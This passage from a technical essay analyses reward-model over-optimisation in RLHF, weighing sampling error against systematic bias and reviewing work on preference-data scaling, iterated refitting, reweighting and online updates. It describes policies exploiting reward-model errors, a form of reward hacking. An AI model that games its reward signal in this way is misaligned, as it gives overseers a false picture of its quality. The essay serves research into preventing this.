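Another audit avoided this difficulty by using mathematics problems with known answers. It tested every combination of the five reward models on 32 candidate answers per problem. Averaging the scores of all five raised the share of problems where the chosen answer was correct by 2.8 percentage points over single models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 5.8. The average still chose a correct answer on only 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had one among the candidates. No other way of combining the scores was clearly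 better at choosing correct answers. The policy solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so these figures may not carry over to stronger policies.

### A shared bias or a shared sample?

Defenders of the sampling-error account can reply, with good reason, that models fitted to the same comparisons also share that sample's errors. In the example of 1,000 equally good answers, suppose developers fit five reward models to the same 100 comparisons per answer. All five give the luckiest answer a score of 0.66. Their errors have a correlation of 1, but they are all due to chance, and a new sample would remove the lucky answer's advantage. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues trained all members of an ensemble on the same data, so the correlations in their experiments don't show how much of the shared error is bias.

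Chance in one dataset is a less convincing explanation for errors about length. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that longer responses are more common among the chosen ones in several separately collected datasets, and independent sampling errors would not all favour length. Chance remains a possible explanation for errors about lists, where the labels show no clear preference.

To separate the two explanations, developers could fit reward models to disjoint random samples of comparisons from the same source, and do so for each of several base models. Each error would then have a part common to all the models, a part due to the base, a part due to the sample of labels, and a remainder specific to the model. Different pairs of reward models share different parts:

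| Pair of reward models | Parts of the error that they share | Example correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same base, same comparisons | common, base, sample | 0.8 |
| Same base, different comparisons | common, base | 0.6 |
| Different bases, same comparisons | common, sample | 0.5 |
| Different bases, different comparisons | common | 0.3 |

With the invented correlations in the last column, the common part would make up 0.3 of the error variance, the base part 0.3 and the label sample 0.2. Four times as many comparisons would reduce the sample's part to about 0.05 and leave the common and base parts unchanged. Developers would have to measure these correlations on responses from tuned policies to see the errors that matter for over-optimisation. They would also need an outside measure of quality, which would repeat the labellers' bias if it came from similar labellers.

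Researchers have run parts of this design, but apparently not all of it. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining and kept the labels the same. They also describe an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) that did the reverse. Bai and colleagues trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with another fitted to a separate part of the preference data. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The base models had the same pretraining data, so the gap may understate the total error. Christian and colleagues came closest to the full design by crossing two base families with two non-overlapping datasets. But those datasets were different collections, not random halves of one, and the study measured which words the reward models favoured, not how far a tuned policy could exploit them.

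## What more preference data and refitted reward models change

The error in a sample average shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so 500 times as much data divides it by about 22. If a reward model's errors behave the same way, a much larger preference dataset should remove most of the shortfall. Refitting the model on new comparisons should cancel whatever the policy gained from the old model's mistakes, much like re-scoring on a fresh sample in sample average approximation (SAA).

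Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, but they had no simple formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues looked for one.

### How much M comparisons can achieve

In their theoretical model, every possible response has its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. Developers choose M pairs of responses without knowing anything about the rewards, and labellers pick the better response in each pair. A policy's gain is the average true reward of its responses minus μ. Whatever the reward model and the training method, a policy within K nats of the starting policy satisfies

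gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K part is the earlier square-root bound, applied to the true reward instead of the error. The M part comes from counting responses. When p = 1, every response suits every prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ and choosing it gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of Z, where Z is the amount by which the highest reward among the compared responses exceeds μ, or zero if none exceeds μ.

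For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(Rᵢ − μ)) over the compared responses, where Rᵢ is the true reward of response i. Each term in that sum has an expected value of exp(t²σ²/2), so

E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2M · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2M) · exp(t²σ²/2).

The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponential. Taking logarithms and dividing by t therefore gives

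E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2M)/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2·log(1 + 2M))/σ, where it equals σ√(2·log(1 + 2M)). When p is smaller, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit a given prompt on average, so pM replaces M.

To show that policies can achieve gains of this order, Aouad and colleagues have developers pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair among them. With noiseless labels this reveals the full ranking, and the policy can choose the best. The table gives both figures in units of σ, for p = 1 and no limit on K:

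| Comparisons M | Upper limit on the gain | Responses that M comparisons can fully rank | Average gain from the best of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8 | 34 | 2.1 |
| 6,000 | 4.3 | 109 | 2.5 |
| 30,000 | 4.7 | 244 | 2.8 |
| 300,000 | 5.2 | 774 | 3.2 |

Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the upper limit by only about 37%. Raising it by another 37% would take about 35 billion comparisons. Noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model don't change this rate of growth, although developers need more comparisons before the noise averages out.

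Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget K in line with log(pM), which is about 12.6 nats for M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1. A smaller budget leaves some information in the data unused, and they warn that a larger one risks over-optimisation.

### Testing the law on language models

A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter chat model. Each of 1,000 prompts had 600 responses, split into 300 pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. They applied best-of-n for a range of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n.

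To see how this peak depends on M, they fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to ten versions of the smallest proxy. R-squared is the share of the variation in the results that a curve accounts for:

| f(M) | R-squared |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The peak grows much more slowly than √M. The results were almost the same when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the ideal KL-penalised policy, which they approximated by reweighting the 8,192 responses. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels for the two smaller proxies, a fit to √(log M) had an R² between 0.947 and 0.963.

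The evidence for the square root of log M over plain log M is weaker. For the smallest proxy, statistical tests could not separate the two, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. With noiseless labels, the tests favoured the square root for both larger proxies. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M. If we make them agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise.

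The design also increases the number of comparisons, the range of topics and the length of training together. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. The proxies made a single pass through the data in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset allowed one training update and the largest 500. The researchers also only selected or reweighted existing responses. Best-of-8,192 moves the policy by 8.0 nats, whereas reinforcement learning can move it much further.

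The proof does not explain the measured curve either. It assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. Under this assumption, with separate pairs as in the experiment, developers would know only that each winner beat one other response. Every winner would have an expected gain of 0.56σ, however many pairs were compared. The expected gain would be zero for responses to the test prompts, which had not appeared in any comparison. The growth in the experiment must therefore come from generalisation, in which the proxy learns features from some responses that help it score others. The theory includes this only through p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a rough measure of how well the data generalise across prompts.

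### Does slow growth support the sampling-error account?

The law describes the peak true reward, not the shortfall, and the peak could grow slowly even if the policy exploited no errors. In the proof that the gain is achievable, the proxy reward of a response is its expected true reward given all the comparisons, which is the posterior mean that Smith and Winkler recommend as a cure for the optimizer's curse. The policy's average proxy reward then equals its average true reward, so there is no shortfall. The gain still grows only as the square root of log M, because the policy can't identify excellent responses that no labeller has compared.

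The law also holds with noiseless labels. The limit then comes from which responses the developers compared, so judging the same pairs again would not raise it.

The shape of the curve counts against the simplest version of the sampling-error account. Suppose the proxy's errors are normal and independent of quality, and their variance equals that of the true reward at 600 comparisons and shrinks in proportion to 1/M. Best-of-n would then achieve 71% of the gain from a perfect reward model at 600 comparisons, 95% at 6,000 and 99.9% at 300,000. The first tenfold increase in data would bring 84% of the total improvement, compared with 41% on the fitted curve.

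Unequal effective sample sizes could explain the slower improvement, because each increase in data would let the reward model learn a few more rare features. But that explanation fits the coverage account equally well, and since the larger datasets also had more varied prompts, this experiment can't distinguish the two accounts.

### A formula for repeated refitting

The theorem assumes that developers choose all the pairs in advance, but they can do better by choosing new pairs based on earlier results. In a knockout tournament, each comparison eliminates one response, so 300,000 noiseless comparisons can find the best of 300,001 responses. In the theoretical model, that response is on average about 4.6σ above the mean, compared with 3.2σ for the best of 774 fully ranked responses. Developers do something similar in iterated RLHF, which repeats the whole cycle with comparisons of the current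 policy's responses.

To predict the benefit, Gao and colleagues used their formula for the gold reward after one round of PPO, d · (α − β·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. They assume that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances d add up from one round to the next. If k rounds together cover a distance d, each of them covers d/k and adds

(d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)).

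The total over k rounds is

d · (α − β·log d + β·log k).

Refitting therefore adds β·d·log k to the gold reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gold reward in a single round peaks at 1.8, when d = 4.5. Covering the same distance in four rounds would give 4.3. The formula implies that k rounds make the peak k times as far out and k times as high, which can't continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once there are so many rounds that each covers too short a distance.

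The α term does not change with k. Gao and colleagues measure selected noise by the difference between α and the slope of the proxy reward, so they conclude that refitting does not change this part of the shortfall. It remains because each new reward model has chance errors of its own, and the policy selects for those in turn.

SAA works the same way if the planner discards the old sample. In the example of 1,000 equal options with 25 observations each, the winner looks 0.65 better than it is. On a fresh sample that advantage disappears, but another option is then overrated by the same amount. The error shrinks only if the planner pools the samples, and pooling four reduces it to 0.32.

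In SAA, though, a new sample provides information about every option, whereas the new comparisons in iterated RLHF cover only what the current policy produces. If the planner takes 25 new observations of the winner alone and pools them with the old ones, the winner's apparent advantage falls from 0.65 to about 0.32. The runner-up, which is overestimated by about 0.59, then becomes the new winner.

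*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes the same cycle for language models, in which the policy has moved on to another overrated kind of response by the time refitting has corrected the first. Corrections may spread faster in a reward model than in this example, since a few new comparisons that lower the value of bullet points would change the scores of thousands of responses. But that depends on how well the reward model generalises.

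### Four rounds of refitting

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested refitting over four rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters, always from the same starting checkpoint. They then tuned a 410-million-parameter policy against it with PPO and a very weak KL penalty. They ran almost every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

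Over-optimisation declined from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. When the policy was restarted from the base model each round, the gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at high KL divergences, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards had narrowed. But for most versions the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and all of them still had some over-optimisation after the fourth.

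The researchers compared several ways of using the accumulated comparisons, and pooling the data from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. SAA would predict this, but pooling also gave the last reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. The researchers didn't train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the base policy's responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the larger sample and how much from the source of the responses.

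The version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons is more informative, because it also avoided the collapse even though its last reward model had no more data than its first. Selected sampling error can't easily explain this. A new reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons should have chance errors of about the same size, and a policy restarted from the base model should exploit them just as much. The later comparisons, however, came from a tuned policy, so they covered the kinds of response that further tuning produces. This is good evidence for the coverage account, at least for small models with little data.

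The starting point of each round also mattered:

- Restarting from the base policy was the most reliable choice. It discards any bad habits from earlier rounds, but also any progress, so each round has to cover the whole distance again.
- Continuing from the previous policy did worst. After over-optimising again in the second round, the policy did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.
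- Starting from a mixture of the previous policy's parameters and those it had started from gave steady improvement, but did not catch up with restarting. Runs that had badly over-optimised still failed to recover.

Continuing from the previous policy most closely matches the formula of Gao and colleagues, in which each round starts where the last one ended. The formula assumes that each round covers only a short distance, but Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 PPO steps in every round, far enough to over-optimise, so the failure of this approach doesn't refute the formula. It shows that a better reward model can't always repair a damaged policy. Prolonged tuning had made this policy's responses less varied, which left it with fewer alternatives to learn from. A planner using SAA avoids this problem if it searches all the options, because its solution to the new sampled problem then doesn't depend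 on where the last search ended.

SAA also converges as the sample grows, because every draw comes from the same distribution. Iterated RLHF is not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues relate it to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data that developers later fit them to. A reward model is performatively stable if developers can tune a policy against it, refit it on that policy's responses and get the same model. Repeated refitting converges to such a model if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the responses. Tuning with PPO generally violates this condition, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy.

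### Refitting without new labels

New comparisons increase the amount of data and also move it closer to the current policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separated the two effects by refitting the reward model to the original comparisons with different weights. If the current policy πᵢ is more likely than the starting policy π₀ to produce the responses a and b, their comparison counts for more. Its weight is

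[πᵢ(a)/π₀(a)] · [πᵢ(b)/π₀(b)].

Suppose the starting policy gives long responses 10% of the time and the current policy gives them 90% of the time. Long responses are now nine times as likely as before, and short ones are a ninth as likely. Of 1,000 original comparisons, about 10 are between two long responses, 180 are between a long and a short one, and 810 are between two short ones. Each comparison of two long responses gets a weight of 9 × 9 = 81, so these 10 comparisons carry 81% of the total weight.

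If extra words help in short responses but hurt in long ones, a reward model that can give length only one value cannot fit both. Without weights, the 810 comparisons of short responses dominate the fit, and the model rewards length. Weighting makes the model fit the long responses that the policy now produces, so it can learn that further length hurts.

The drawback is more sampling error. With such unequal weights, an average over the 1,000 comparisons is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 15. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight, and they suggest making the weights less extreme to reduce the noise. The method also can't help with kinds of response that never appear in the original data.

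Refitting the reward model after every change in the policy would take too many resources, so it was refitted at intervals. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, the final policies were better than those from standard PPO, DPO and two related methods.

This result is hard to explain by selected sampling error alone. The reweighted data contain no new information, and the weights make the estimates noisier. If the reward model could represent the true reward and erred only by chance, reweighting should have made the policy worse. The improvement suggests that part of the problem was a reward model that fitted the starting policy's responses at the expense of others. Ackermann and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that if the reward model can't represent people's true preferences, even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy need not lead to the best policy.

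### When refitting fails

Gauthier and colleagues studied a case in which refitting itself fails. In their simulation, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the true reward was highest at one target point. The reward model was a small neural network. In each of 4,000 rounds, it received five new points with their exact true rewards and trained on the most recent 50 points. The policy first moved towards the target, then drifted away and never reached it.

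The labels contained no noise, so random labelling errors can't have caused the failure. Enlarging the network from 32 to 256 units in each hidden layer largely prevented it. So did keeping all the data from earlier rounds, which is consistent with the benefit Wolf and colleagues found from pooling data. Keeping only the last 500 points did not reliably prevent the failure. A small network trained only on recent data can lose what it had learned about other regions, and the policy can then exploit errors there that earlier data had already corrected.

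They also propose a correction based on how scores change when developers refit the reward model. If a response's lead over a reference response shrinks after refitting, the old model probably overrated it, so the method lowers its score further. This resembles re-scoring an SAA solution on a fresh sample, except that the policy uses the result during training. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, the corrected policy won 54.6% of its non-tied comparisons with ordinary iterated RLHF. A version that calculated the correction from the true preferences won 63.2%, but developers would not have those preferences for every candidate response. Both figures come from single training runs in which only the reward model's final layer was trainable.

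### Updating after every batch

The more often developers refit, the less time a policy has to exploit any one version of the reward model. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several schedules at Google DeepMind, using a policy with 9 billion parameters and simulated labels from a much larger reward model:

| Schedule | Responses that labellers compare | When the models change |
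|---|---|---|
| Offline | all from the starting policy | once, after all the comparisons |
| Periodic | from the latest policy | every 25,600 comparisons, restarting both models and pooling the data |
| Online | from the current policy | after every 64 comparisons, without restarting |

They report that periodic refitting improves on offline training, and that shorter periods help more but require more computation. Their best online method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method with 200,000. They expect from the trend that a million online comparisons would match a billion offline ones, but this extrapolates well beyond the data.

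If offline gains grow as slowly as Aouad and colleagues found, choosing better responses to compare could easily help more than collecting ten times as many comparisons. The best method achieved its tenfold saving in comparisons by combining frequent refitting with estimates of the reward model's uncertainty, which it used to decide which responses to compare. The study measured win rates against the starting policy, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from less over-optimisation.

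Frequent updates alone did not make training stable either. With earlier online methods, performance rose and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response, which changes how the policy learns, not the reward model or its data. Some failures that look like over-optimisation may therefore come from the policy's training, and more comparisons or a better reward model might not fix them.
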